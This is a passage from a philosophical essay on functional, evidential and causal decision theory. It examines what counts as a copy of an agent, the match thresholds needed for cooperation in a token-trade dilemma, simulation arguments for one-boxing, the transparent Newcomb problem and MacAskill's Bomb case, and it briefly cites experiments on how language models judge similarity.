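3. Nothing about the system itself makes one interpretation correct.
4. So there is no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm, and FDT's advice is indeterminate.

MacAskill supports the claims about interpretation by comparing two calculators. An ordinary calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048. A foreign one shows −7336, and in general it has a minus sign wherever the ordinary one has none, and vice versa. If the minus sign means the same in that country as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If the sign there marks a number as positive, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different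 notation. The foreign calculator is physically the same either way. MacAskill thinks a predictor's simulation of the player is open to interpretation in the same way, so that she should take one box if the simulation is interpreted as running her algorithm and both if it is not.

FDT's defenders could look for a theory of when a physical process carries out a computation, but MacAskill expects this to make the problem worse. Most such theories require a mapping from the process's states to the computation's states. Many mappings are usually available, so a single process runs many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the agent's procedure. If the procedure's output were different, the economy would then be different too, and the agent would have to take that into account when choosing between boxes.

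Differences in notation seem to be a less serious problem than having too many possible mappings. Suppose the predictor has connected a device like the foreign calculator to a machine that fills the opaque box. The player needs to know whether the box is full if her procedure outputs "one box". The wiring determines which display causes the machine to fill the box, and translating the display doesn't change that. But if any mapping is allowed, almost any system could be counted as running the player's procedure.

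### What does it mean to suppose a different output?

Even if two systems clearly run the same procedure, an FDT agent still has to consider what would follow if that procedure gave an output it does not in fact give. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that this means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and that there are no good models of how to do so.

Mathematicians suppose falsehoods, for example that there is a largest prime, to derive a contradiction. In such proofs they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and any statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

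An agent could try to block these inferences, but Schwarz thinks its probabilities would then become incoherent. The agent must remain certain of elementary arithmetic to calculate anything, and elementary arithmetic entails that the procedure has its actual output. The agent would therefore be certain of the axioms while denying something that follows from them. Demski responds with logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims without requiring certainty about everything that the known facts entail. But Demski concedes that it has so far produced only something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities than to the suppositions that FDT needs.

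Schwarz is also unsure how much the supposition covers. Supposing that FDT recommends an act in some problem means supposing something about everyone who follows FDT and ever faces that problem. Schwarz imagines a son who is deciding whether to have children. The son knows that children would make him miserable, but has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son would quite possibly not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children, and he has a much worse life than a follower of CDT would. It is also unclear whether supposing a different output in one problem changes FDT's output in others. If it does, an agent might choose an act in one problem for the sake of what a different act achieves in another.

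Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares did not instead have the agent suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a given act in this problem. Such agents could exist, so the agent would not be supposing something impossible. This would also help the son, who could suppose that he was a different kind of person without supposing anything about his father. But it would lose some of the cases that FDT is meant to cover. The supposition would change what a predictor saw when examining the agent, as well as any clone made from the agent, but it would not change a system that matched the agent for any other reason.

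### Do the replies need a fact about sameness?

One reply to the calculator argument, from the discussion of the post by Bentham's Bulldog, is that two systems count as the same if learning one's output helps to work out the other's. The two calculators pass this test, since anyone who knows what one shows can write down what the other shows. The person who proposed the test accepts that it works only for programs that are hard enough to run for a shortcut to be useful, which may rule out calculators, because everyone already knows what they will show. But an agent only needs the test to find other instances of itself, and it doesn't know its own output while it is deciding.

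The proposer also denies that this is mere correlation, and returns to the twin written in the language with swapped capitals. The agent is in a red room and the twin is in a blue one. The agent assumes that its program outputs "cooperate" and considers the full record of steps leading to that output. If the record is still valid after swapping "red" and "blue" throughout, the program would cooperate in the blue room too. The agent can then conclude that the twin would also cooperate, given a proof that translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does.

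Deduction of this kind excludes the gene, because no proof leads from a program's output to its owner's genes. It also correctly rejects the program that keeps in red rooms and gives in green ones, because swapping the colours in its record does not produce a valid record. But people have no source code to translate, and a predictor whose model of the player is right 90% of the time gives the agent nothing to prove. If the agent accepts any helpful information in place of a proof, the test no longer excludes the gene, and it also admits calculations that are plainly different. In *Notes on Can you control the past*, his comments on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Soares describes one person checking whether 7 divides 1331 and another checking whether 1331 is prime, which includes dividing it by 7. An answer to either question can help with the other, but they are not the same question.

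Pragmatic FDT, the modified theory that distinguished between crude and clever predictors, uses relabelling instead. Let f be the agent's procedure and g some other process. They match if there is a one-to-one relabelling α of the inputs and another, β, of the outputs such that

g(α(x)) = β(f(x))

for every input x that matters. For the two calculators, α leaves the sums alone and β reverses the sign. The relabelling can ignore irrelevant detail, so every way of typing a sum counts as one input.

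The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. It then looks for matches by ordinary means, such as comparing code, trying varied inputs or testing a predictor with randomised trials. It weights each match by the probability that the match is real, and departs from CDT only if acting on a match gives a better result. The theory's author points out that nobody has proposed a match with the US economy that an agent could understand and benefit from.

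The formula alone is too easy to satisfy. If the agent gives and a coin lands heads, a relabelling β that maps "give" to "heads" makes the coin match the agent on this decision. So the agent must have grounds for the relabelling before it knows the outputs, either because it has seen the two vary together or because it understands the mechanism. This requirement rules out the coin, and it rules out the economy unless someone can state the mapping in advance and use it to predict something. In that case, the agent's choice would be informative about the economy, and the economy would no longer be obviously irrelevant.

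The restriction to matches that benefit the agent is harder to defend. Suppose the organiser of the token trade makes two clones of the agent. One plays against the agent. The other plays elsewhere, and if it gives its token away, the agent is billed $500. The agent finds both matches, and initially assumes that the clones will keep their tokens. If it considers only the match with its opponent, giving looks worth $200. If it considers both, its best option is to keep its token and get $100. Under the theory as stated, the agent acts on whichever match offers the higher payoff, so it gives. Both clones then give as well, and the agent loses $300. It should have considered every match it believed in, including the one that would cost it money.

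Soares replies that a match on one limited decision is much easier to find than a match of whole minds. Carlsmith had imagined a duplicate who would copy everything he did, even drawing a demon kitten eating a windmill. That requires a second instance of the entire mind, but cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma requires only a second instance of the part that makes the decision. Soares imagines a predictor called Omicron, who can't predict what a player will draw but can easily predict whether she will take one box.

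Two people can also run the same decision procedure on one problem but not on another. If a little arithmetic shows that they are in a stag hunt, where both do best by hunting the stag together but either would get nothing by hunting it alone, they do the same short calculation and reach the same conclusion. If they instead have to draw something that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, that calculation no longer guides them and their decision procedures no longer match.

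This partly answers the worry about agents that approximate an ideal theory in different ways. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* treats a decision procedure as a complete table of situations and responses, so two procedures that differ in one row are distinct. If Soares is right, only the row for the present decision matters, provided both agents use the same calculation to fill it in.

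But the stag hunt is a favourable example, because a CDT agent who expects the other player to hunt the stag will hunt it too, without considering whether their decision procedures match. In the token trade, each player is tempted to keep their token, and any trait that inclines a player to look for an exception can affect the decision. Soares accepts that much more of a person's character affects their choice in Newcomb's problem when they are wavering than when they have settled on a rule. Limited matches should therefore be common among agents that follow the same simple rule, and rarer among people who haven't made up their minds.

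### A copy that exists by coincidence

In the 2014 discussion under *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, a critic proposed a program that tests what counts as a copy. It involves updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT that chooses the policy with the best expected result before taking its observations into account. The program, which the critic called BOT, ignores whom it is playing and makes the move that UDT would make against BOT:

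BOT(any opponent) = UDT(BOT)

When UDT plays the token trade against BOT, it calculates that BOT will make the same choice, so it will get $100 if it keeps its token and $200 if it gives it. UDT therefore gives, which means BOT gives to every opponent. A CDT agent playing against BOT keeps its token and gets $300. If BOT contains CDT's code instead, it keeps its token against every opponent, and none can get more than $100.

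| | BOT contains UDT's code | BOT contains CDT's code |
|---|---|---|
| **UDT plays** | $200 | $100 |
| **CDT plays** | $300 | $100 |

The critic took this as a case where CDT beats UDT even though nobody has read the player's mind, since BOT contains UDT's code by coincidence. UDT's defenders compared how each theory does when it plays a version of BOT that contains its own code, where UDT gets $200 and CDT gets $100. The critic kept BOT the same and changed the player, in which case CDT gets $300 and UDT gets $200.

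BOT contains a run of UDT on the same decision that UDT now faces, which is enough for a theory that counts every place where the agent's procedure runs. BOT as a whole is still not a copy of UDT, because it gives to every opponent, while UDT would keep its token against a simple machine that always gives. The critic objected that BOT is just the simple machine written in a strange way. The two do compute the same function of their opponents, so an inspector could not tell them apart by playing against them and would have to look inside. But UDT keeps its token against the simple machine and gives it to BOT, because only BOT's move comes from UDT's own reasoning.

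Whether the coincidence matters depends on who is choosing. Suppose a designer is deciding which program to enter in the game. If someone will build BOT from whatever she enters, she should enter UDT and get $200 instead of $100. If BOT contains UDT's code by coincidence, BOT will give regardless of what she enters, so she should enter CDT and get $300. But a UDT program already in the game cannot output "keep" while a working copy of it outputs "give" on the same input, no matter how the copy came to exist. By the standards of FDT and EDT, it should give. A follower of CDT would still keep, and so would an agent that used Schwarz's alternative supposition, because BOT would have been the same if the agent had been of a different kind.

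UDT can do better if it can see a difference between itself and the copy. Suppose the player is red and the copy inside BOT believes it is blue. The rule "give if blue, keep if red" then earns the player $300. The critic removed this advantage by having BOT choose the copy's irrelevant experiences at random, in line with what UDT would expect. If red and blue are equally likely for both the player and the copy, the rule earns an average of $200 when the player is red and $100 when it is blue, or $150 overall. UDT therefore goes back to always giving, which earns $200.

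An agent that finds its own code in an unfamiliar system should rarely attribute the match to chance. There are 2^1000 possible 1,000-bit programs, so copying or a common source is a far better explanation. Unlike coincidence, either one also gives the agent some reason to expect the code it has not inspected to match.

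## How accurate must a copy be, and what breaks the match?

An agent that finds an imperfect copy of itself has to decide how much imperfection it can accept. Under EDT, the answer depends on the payoffs. Let p be the match probability (R in the calculation for Newcomb's problem). In the token trade, the two options are worth, in dollars:

Giving: 200p

Keeping: 100p + 300(1 − p) = 300 − 200p

Giving is worth more when p exceeds 0.75. The threshold in Newcomb's problem was 0.5005, so a copy that matches the agent 70% of the time is accurate enough to justify taking one box but not giving away a token.

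The thresholds differ because the sure loss is a different fraction of the possible gain in each case. Giving costs the agent a sure $100 and raises the probability that the copy gives from 1 − p to p. Since the copy's giving is worth $200 to the agent, that rise has to be more than one half. A one-boxer gives up $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000, so the rise only has to exceed one in a thousand. Lewis noted that if the sure prize is large enough relative to the other prize, the conflict between the theories disappears and everyone should defect. If keeping a token brought a sure $190 instead of $100, the copy would have to match more than 97.5% of the time for giving to be worthwhile.

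*Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), a classification of two-player games by psychologists at the University of Haifa, gives the threshold for any prisoner's dilemma:

p* = (T − S) / (T − S + R − P)

Here T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, S for cooperating against a defector, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. In the theory behind the formula, p is each player's own estimate of how alike the two players are, so one player's estimate may be above the threshold while the other's is below it.

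The match probability can also differ between the agent's two choices. Suppose a copy mirrors the agent half the time and otherwise keeps its token. The copy then matches the agent half the time if the agent gives, and every time if the agent keeps. Lewis's formula uses the average of these two probabilities. Here the average is 0.75, the break-even value, so giving and keeping are both worth $100.

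It is often easier to estimate the probability b that the link between the two choices is intact. Giving earns the agent $100 more if the link is intact, since both get $200 instead of $100, and $100 less if it is broken, whatever the copy does. So the agent should give if b is above one half. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define a similar quantity, the probability that another player would make the same change of strategy as the agent rather than stay put. They also find that a value above one half is enough to make mutual cooperation the only equilibrium in their prisoner's dilemma. Requiring b to exceed one half is no more lenient than requiring p to exceed 0.75, because a copy whose link is broken will still sometimes match by accident.

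### Estimating the match from the copier

The agent can estimate b by inspecting the copier and finding out what has happened to the copy since it was made. It needs to know how often the copier makes errors, how often an error affects this kind of decision, and how often a copy's later experience changes how it decides.

Suppose the copier's records show errors in 12% of its copies, and a quarter of those errors affect the part of the program that handles trades. Then 3% of copies have a relevant error. The agent's copy has been running separately for a month, and among other pairs separated for that long, 20% had come to handle trades differently. If errors and later experience are independent,

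b = 0.97 × 0.80 = 0.776

If a copy whose link is broken is equally likely to give or keep, it matches by chance half the time, so p is 0.776 + 0.112 = 0.888. Giving is worth about $178 and keeping about $122, so the agent should give.

The copier's overall error rate matters little in this example. Even if every copy contained an error, b would be 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.6, and the agent should still give. But if half of all pairs diverged within a month, b would reach only 0.5 even with a flawless copier.

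The hardest figure to find is how often an error affects the decision. Leslie's examples show that a difference can have large effects or almost none. The tiny gravitational pull of a spectator would soon alter the paths of billiard balls on a frictionless table, yet two bows can shoot arrows at almost the same speed even though the grain of their wood is different. Similarly, an error is more likely to affect the decision if the agent wavers until the last moment than if it decides by a simple calculation.

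Tests of other pairs are informative only if they resemble the real decision. Carlsmith points out that twins with slightly different psychologies might quickly stop matching when playing around with toy money, yet still match when the stakes are real, and only matching under real stakes is relevant to a real trade.

Experiments by Kundu and colleagues show how easily an agent can rely on the wrong kind of similarity. They told five language models that they were playing a prisoner's dilemma against a player with a given similarity score from a particular test. Two of the tests were die rolls and coin tosses. Only two of the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, recognised those scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. When the models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's answers and explanations, they could rate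 it as much more like themselves than its answers justified. On very hard exam questions, pairs of models gave quite different answers but still judged each other similar.

### What makes perfect copies differ

Two perfect copies of a deterministic program always produce the same output from the same input. Kundu and colleagues say that an exact copy of an agent built on a language model would need the same underlying model, stored at the same numerical precision, with the same surrounding software and instructions. Such pairs are rare, and even they can produce different outputs.

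The simplest way to break the match is to give the copies different inputs. If one copy is in a red room and the other in a green one, the agent can check in the code whether the program responds to the colour. Carlsmith imagines twins in a red hat and a blue hat and thinks their choices would very plausibly remain strongly correlated. He is less sure about a light that tells one twin that the other has already chosen. Some people would cooperate with the light off but defect with it on, because they would decide that they could no longer influence the other's choice. The light is more likely than the hat to break the match because it gives the agent something to reason about.

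Different names, like different hats, seem unlikely to break the match between two copies. In *Re*, an email about games between copies, Finney (2002) could not see why it would matter if someone told two fresh copies which of them was A and which was B before they played a prisoner's dilemma, since the payoffs are the same for both. That is right for a program that reasons only from the payoffs, but the names could matter if the program also contains an instruction that applies only to A.

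Independent randomness breaks the match even when the inputs are the same. Suppose both copies give with probability g, each using its own random numbers. Once the agent knows g, the move it happens to draw says nothing about the copy's move, because g screens it off. The agent's choice of g is a different matter, since the copy uses the same g. Each then expects

200g² + 300g(1 − g) + 100(1 − g)² = 100 + 100g

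The best choice is g = 1, which makes the random numbers irrelevant. If the copies share their random numbers, they match for any value of g.

### One player looks and the other does not

Inspecting a copy can break the match by giving the agent information that the copy lacks. Suppose the agent and its perfect copy both follow the rule "give if you have verified that the other player is your copy, and otherwise keep". The agent reads the copy's code and finds that it is the same as its own. The copy cannot read the agent's code, so it keeps while the agent gives, and the agent ends up with nothing. The agent was right that their code was identical, but their rule depends on a verification that only the agent could make.

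The agent can restore the match by choosing as it would have chosen without looking, because that is the choice the copy is making. But matching choices are not always cooperative. Suppose that both players follow EDT, and that a player who has not looked assigns probability c to the other being its copy and the remaining probability to the other being a stranger whose choice is unrelated to its own. By the earlier arithmetic, a player who has not looked gives if c is above one half. So an agent that ignores its inspection gives, as its copy does, if c is 0.8, but both keep if c is 0.2.

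The agent will find it harder to ignore the inspection if the code also lets it work out the copy's move. If it sees that the copy will give, its own choice is no longer evidence about that move, and EDT recommends keeping for $300. Yet the agent would have wanted a different rule before it knew which player would look. Suppose the organiser tosses a coin to decide who looks, and the players can adopt a shared rule beforehand. If they agree to give without looking but keep after looking, they average $150, whereas if they agree to give whatever they see, each gets $200. If the player who can't look expects the other to keep, it has no reason to give, and both end up with $100.

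One-way inspection is harmless when the shared procedure would produce the same move with or without the finding. Otherwise, the agent needs a policy of ignoring the finding, and the copy must be able to expect that policy. Carlsmith suspects that any attractive version of EDT needs a policy like this, chosen from a standpoint that excludes some of what the agent now knows. He also thinks it very unclear which standpoint to use. In the token trade, the natural standpoint is just before the coin toss, but many real inspections have no such obvious starting point.

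Both players can inspect each other without causing the problem if each learns only that the other has the same code, because they then gain the same information. If each also learned the other's move in advance, Carlsmith's point about loops would apply. Either the agent does what the copy has seen it do, or the description of the case is false.

### Which choices count as the same?

An inspector who reports that two copies always do the same thing also needs to specify what counts as the same. Suppose one copy is in a red room, where the left button gives the token, and the other is in a green room, where the left button keeps it. If the copies always press the same button, one gets $300 and the other gets nothing, but if they always make the same choice to give or keep, they get equal amounts. The agent has to know whether its procedure chooses between buttons or between giving and keeping.

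In a symmetric game, *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* treats two choices as similar if they give both players the same payoff. This correctly pairs giving with giving, for $200 each, and keeping with keeping, for $100 each. An agent that mistakenly paired giving with keeping would also have to reverse its threshold, and give only if the supposed match probability was below 0.25. In asymmetric games the pairing is less clear, and the paper offers several methods, such as comparing the payoffs' sizes or ranks.

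Payoffs cannot always determine which of one player's options corresponds to which of the other's. The forum post *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* describes two games in which each player chooses heads or tails. Both players win a point if their choices match in the correlation game, or if they differ in the anti-correlation game. Perfect copies always win the correlation game, whichever side they choose. In the anti-correlation game, they always lose if they are deterministic, and win half the time if each can toss its own coin. Yet swapping the names of one player's options turns either game into the other. Every outcome in both games pays the two players equally, so the payoffs give no reason to pair heads with heads rather than with tails.

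Superrationality, the view that players who know they reason alike should pick the best option for them all to take, therefore gives different results for games that standard game theory treats as equivalent. The post accepts the reasoning in both games and concludes that we should not expect such theories to be as tidy as classical game theory. I think this is less paradoxical than it sounds, because the copies share a procedure that responds to the word "heads", and renaming one player's options changes what that procedure does in the world.

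The copies can do better if something distinguishes them. One commenter suggests numbering the players, so that player 1 takes option 1 and player 2 takes option 2. The post's author replies that players who can see their numbers need not match in the prisoner's dilemma either. This is true, but a single program can choose its option by number in the penny game and, in the token trade, give regardless of its number.

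Communication alone does not help perfect copies make different choices, because each would send the message it was about to receive. It does help if each copy also has independent random bits, although randomness threatened the match in the token trade. Another commenter borrows a method from distributed computing in which each copy draws a random n-bit number, they exchange numbers, and the copy with the smaller one takes heads. The method fails only if they draw the same number, which has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten bits.

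### Why a causal reasoner ignores even a perfect match

A follower of CDT can accept every estimate of p given so far and still keep the token, as Lewis would, because its own move does not cause the copy's. Some language models reason similarly. In experiments by Kundu and colleagues, GPT 5.4 mini defected even at a similarity score of 100% and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not affect.

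Leslie replies that the argument proves too much. He replaces the copy with an actor who watches the agent and imitates it almost perfectly, so the agent's move causes the actor's. A table of the four outcomes still shows that keeping pays $100 more in each column, but nobody should be persuaded by it here. The table alone therefore cannot justify keeping against a copy. The CDT agent can reply that it uses the table only when its act has no effect on which column it is in, so it would give to the actor and keep against the copy.

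Carlsmith objects to the numbers that CDT uses. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that its perfect copy will keep. CDT then values giving at $2 and keeping at $102. But an agent that gives to a perfect copy will get $200, so it should not expect $2 from giving. A defender of CDT can agree that $2 is a poor forecast but reply that it was never meant as one. On this view, the calculation compares what each act would add to a situation that is already fixed, and the $200 is only good news about that situation.

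A CDT agent does take similarity into account when it chooses early enough, just as CDT recommends binding oneself to one-boxing before the forecast. Finney asks whether someone about to be copied should firmly decide to cooperate. A CDT agent that cares how both copies fare should do so if the decision will bind them both.

A CDT agent can also have a reason to cooperate if its choice affects how similar it appears. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), two players each submit a policy with a threshold, and each policy cooperates if the measured difference between the two thresholds is no greater than its own threshold. The measurement includes random noise between 0 and 1. In one example, cooperating gives the other player 3 points, and defecting gives the defector 1 point. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. A player who lowers its threshold to 0.9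 defects 20% of the time and gains 0.2 points on average. But this also raises the measured difference by 0.1, so the other policy defects 10% of the time, which loses the player an average of 0.3 points. Neither player gains by lowering its threshold, even though both see only a noisy number and not each other's code.

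## What follows if the mechanism is a simulation of the agent?

A follower of CDT keeps her token even against a perfect copy of herself, but she may take only one box from a predictor that uses such a copy. Suppose she inspects the predictor and finds that it runs a full simulation of her. It shows the simulated player two boxes that look like the real ones, and puts the million in the real opaque box if the simulated player takes only one. Both players have the same memories and see the same room, so neither can tell whether she is the original, whose opaque box is already full or empty, or the simulation, whose choice will determine whether the predictor fills the real box.

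If she is the simulation, her choice affects the contents in the ordinary way, with the cause before the effect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the calculation for a player who cares about the original's winnings. Let q be her credence, or degree of belief, that she is the simulation. If she is, taking one box makes the original $1,000,000 richer than taking both would. If she is the original, it makes her $1,000 poorer. Under CDT, the advantage of taking one box is therefore

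q × $1,000,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000

which is positive whenever q is above 1/1001. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, one-boxing is better by $499,500.

The calculation never uses the fact that the two players will probably choose alike. In the discussion under *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post that presents the same argument, Neal treats them as two people making two decisions. The only odd thing is that the player doesn't know which of them she is, and Neal thinks this is less strange than it sounds. Someone might know she is descended from a famous person without knowing whether she is the grandchild or great-grandchild, and causal reasoning would still work for her.

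The predictor has to keep both players from knowing which of them is simulated. If the simulated player saw a sign on the wall saying she was simulated, she would take one box for the original's sake. The original, seeing no sign, would take both and leave with $1,001,000, and the forecast would be wrong. One reader of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the simulated player finds when she opens the box, and another asked why the predictor shouldn't just end the simulation. The predictor can end it as soon as she has chosen, before she sees what is in the box.

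### How likely is it that the player is the simulation?

An argument about duplicates supports setting q at one half. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message from senders who never mislead anyone. They have created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate has the same experiences, including reading the same message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender, they will torture him. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and so should surrender.

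The principle behind this is that an agent should give equal credence to two predicaments if they feel exactly the same and belong to the same possible world. An ordinary life and a life as a brain in a vat belong to different possible worlds, so the principle doesn't require us to give them equal credence. For the same reason, a player can't use it to work out how likely a predictor is to run simulations. It implies a q of one half only once she has learned that there is exactly one simulation.

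Elga defends the principle with the case of Al, whom researchers duplicate while he sleeps. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. When Al wakes, he should give heads a probability of 10%, and learning that he is Al should not change this. Elga adds that it should also stay at 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Only one division of his credence meets all of these requirements:

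| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 5% | 5% |
| **Tails** | 45% | 45% |

The last requirement is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a version in which the researchers let only Al wake if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes has learned nothing new about the coin. He shouldn't be sure that it landed heads just because he remembers being Al. The duplicate, who wakes in nine runs out of ten, has the same memories and would be just as sure, but wrong.

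A player who cannot inspect the predictor needs some other reason to think that it runs a simulation. Aaronson, who gave an early version of the argument for one-boxing in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), holds that a reliable predictor must contain something like another copy of the player. She could base her choice on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters, so the predictor would need to know almost everything about her. Aaronson calls the problem of predicting her "you-complete".

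This is persuasive for a predictor like Leslie's, which was right even when the player tried to choose at random, but much less so for an ordinary Newcomb problem. Most people don't choose boxes by counting letters, and a predictor needs to be right only slightly more than half the time for EDT to recommend one-boxing. People can predict one another that well without containing copies of one another.

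A predictor might also simulate the player only some of the time. Cooper and colleagues describe one that tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it runs the simulation, so it is right 75% of the time. Philosophers disagree about what the player should believe. "Halfers" think that facing the boxes gives her no evidence about the coin, so she should assign probability one half to tails and one quarter to being the simulation. "Thirders" count the players she might be, one if the coin landed heads and two if it landed tails, and so put the probability that she is the simulation at one third, which, like the halfers' one quarter, is far above 1/1001.

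More generally, suppose the predictor runs the simulation with probability s and otherwise fills the box at random. A thirder's credence in being the simulation is then s/(1 + s), which is above 1/1001 exactly when s is above 0.001. A thirder who follows CDT and cares about the original therefore one-boxes above that threshold. EDT has the same threshold, because s is also the difference between the probability of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing. A halfer who follows CDT needs an s about twice as large.

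### Where the argument fails

A selfish player has no reason to help the original if she is the simulation. If the predictor shuts the simulation down after the choice and she cares only about what she receives, the simulation gets nothing whatever she does, while the original gets an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. Under CDT she should therefore take both, however confident she is that she is the simulation. Dr. Evil has reason to surrender even if he is selfish, because the threat is to torture the duplicate, and he might be the duplicate.

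She doesn't have to care much about the original. If q is one half, she only needs to value a dollar for the original, when she is the simulation, at more than a tenth of a cent of her own money. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* suggests that anyone designing an agent would want it to care about its original. Carlsmith replies that this changes the agent's preferences, whereas a decision theory should also advise agents who don't care about their originals.

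The argument also fails if the player can tell that she is not a simulation, for example because she is certain that she is conscious and that nothing inside the predictor is. *Outside the Box*, an article from the physics institute FQXi, describes a suggestion that a predictor could use counterfactual quantum computation, which infers the result of a computation without performing it. The predictor might then learn what a simulation would have chosen without creating a second conscious player.

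Cooper and colleagues suggest a possible reply, that whether a player identifies with a process should depend only on how it behaves or functions. If the prediction is certain to equal her choice, perhaps she should treat it as an exact copy of herself even when nobody has simulated her. But she would then have to believe that she may be an entry in someone else's calculation, which is a lot to accept for the sake of a decision theory. The reply also brings back the question of which processes count as running her procedure.

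If she inspects the predictor and finds that it analyzed her code without running it, or relied on statistics about people like her, she can conclude that she is the original. A follower of CDT then goes back to taking both boxes.

Carlsmith thinks doubts about being a simulation could not rescue CDT even if they always arose. In the token trade, each copy collects its own winnings, so a selfish player who doesn't know which copy she is can still see that keeping her token earns her $100 more, whichever she is. She may even know which she is from the colour of her hat. Carlsmith finds it crazy to defect against a perfect deterministic copy in either case, so uncertainty about which copy she is can't be the reason to cooperate. He also imagines playing many practice rounds of Newcomb's problem with play money and finding the opaque box full every time he takes only that box. He would become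 convinced that he should take one box when the money was real, and would hardly think about whether he was a simulation.

Cooper and colleagues can extend the argument to some twins by treating one twin as if she ran simulations of the other. In their example, Dorothea's twin Theodora takes a drug that makes her forget, and faces the same prisoner's dilemma twice. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would cooperate with the same probability if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, and five times out of six did what most of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. Because she faces the dilemma twice, there would be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea's credence that she is a simulation is 6/7.

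With these beliefs, CDT can support the policy that Dorothea would have chosen in advance. But if she looked inside Theodora, she might find no simulations, and would then have to keep believing that she was probably a simulation herself. The approach also requires that Theodora's probability never jumps in response to a tiny change in Dorothea's. Cooper and colleagues show that where it does jump, in some cases no reasonable beliefs about who she is can always reconcile CDT with the best policy.

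### What if she has already seen the result?

So far the player has not known what the predictor forecast, but in the transparent Newcomb problem she can see into both boxes. The predictor puts the million in one box if it expects her to take only that box when she sees it is full. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces the problem to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper.

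Suppose she sees the million. Taking both boxes gives her $1,001,000 and taking one gives her $1,000,000. Her choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains, so EDT now recommends taking both, as CDT does. An accurate predictor can foresee this, so followers of either theory will usually find the box empty and leave with $1,000.

FDT instead asks what her procedure should output when she sees a full box. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that she takes both boxes whenever the second is empty. Her expected winnings are then:

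One box when full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Both boxes when full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So under FDT she should leave the $1,000 behind, even though she can see the million.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare her to a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue him only if he will pay $1,000 once they reach the city. Many people think he should pay, although he gains nothing by paying once he is safe. The two cases have the same structure, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge them differently only because of how the stories are told.

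They also argue that a rational agent should never expect information to make her worse off. A follower of EDT would want a blindfold. If the predictor took the blindfold into account, she would face the ordinary Newcomb problem, which is worth $990,000 to her instead of $11,000. She should therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing the boxes. A follower of CDT wouldn't pay for a blindfold, because she would take both boxes even with it on.

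Greene explains the disagreement by asking what an experimenter would vary. If the experimenter varies the act and keeps the contents of the box the same, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. If the experimenter varies the decision theory that people follow and lets the predictor respond, those whose theory recommends taking one box end up far richer. Both results are correct, but a follower of CDT who can already see the million can't learn from either what she gains by turning down the $1,000.

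To find out what a player would do on seeing a full box, the predictor has to show one to the simulated player, so a player who sees the million can't be sure she is the original. If the simulation is perfect and she is disposed to take both boxes, the original never sees a full box, so a player who sees one must be the simulation. If she is instead disposed to take one box, both the original and the simulation see a full box, and she is equally likely to be either, so q is one half. On this argument, a follower of CDT who cares about the original should take one box in either case.

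### Bomb

With the transparent boxes, a player who follows FDT gives up $1,000 while collecting a million. MacAskill's case Bomb, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, makes the same kind of policy fatal. A player must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her, planning to leave Left empty if it predicted she would take Left and to put a bomb there if it predicted Right. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She finds a note it wrote, saying that it predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

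Under both CDT and EDT, the agent should take Right. Under FDT, she should take Left, because if her procedure output "Left", the simulation would have output "Left" too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100.

MacAskill thinks this violates a principle that any decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent knows what state the world is in and what each option will give her, she should choose the option that gives her the most. The player knows the bomb is in Left, so how it got there no longer matters. Even if she doubts that anyone can be completely certain of this, MacAskill says a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

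Demski sees her position as one very unlucky result of a good policy. Before the forecast, a player disposed to take Left has a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death and otherwise pays nothing. A player who would take Right on seeing the bomb is almost certain to pay $100. If she values her life at a trillion dollars, the policy of taking Left costs her a trillionth of a dollar on average. Taking Right would be the better policy only if she valued her life at more than $10²⁶. Demski compares her to a gambler who takes a bet at very good odds, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational.

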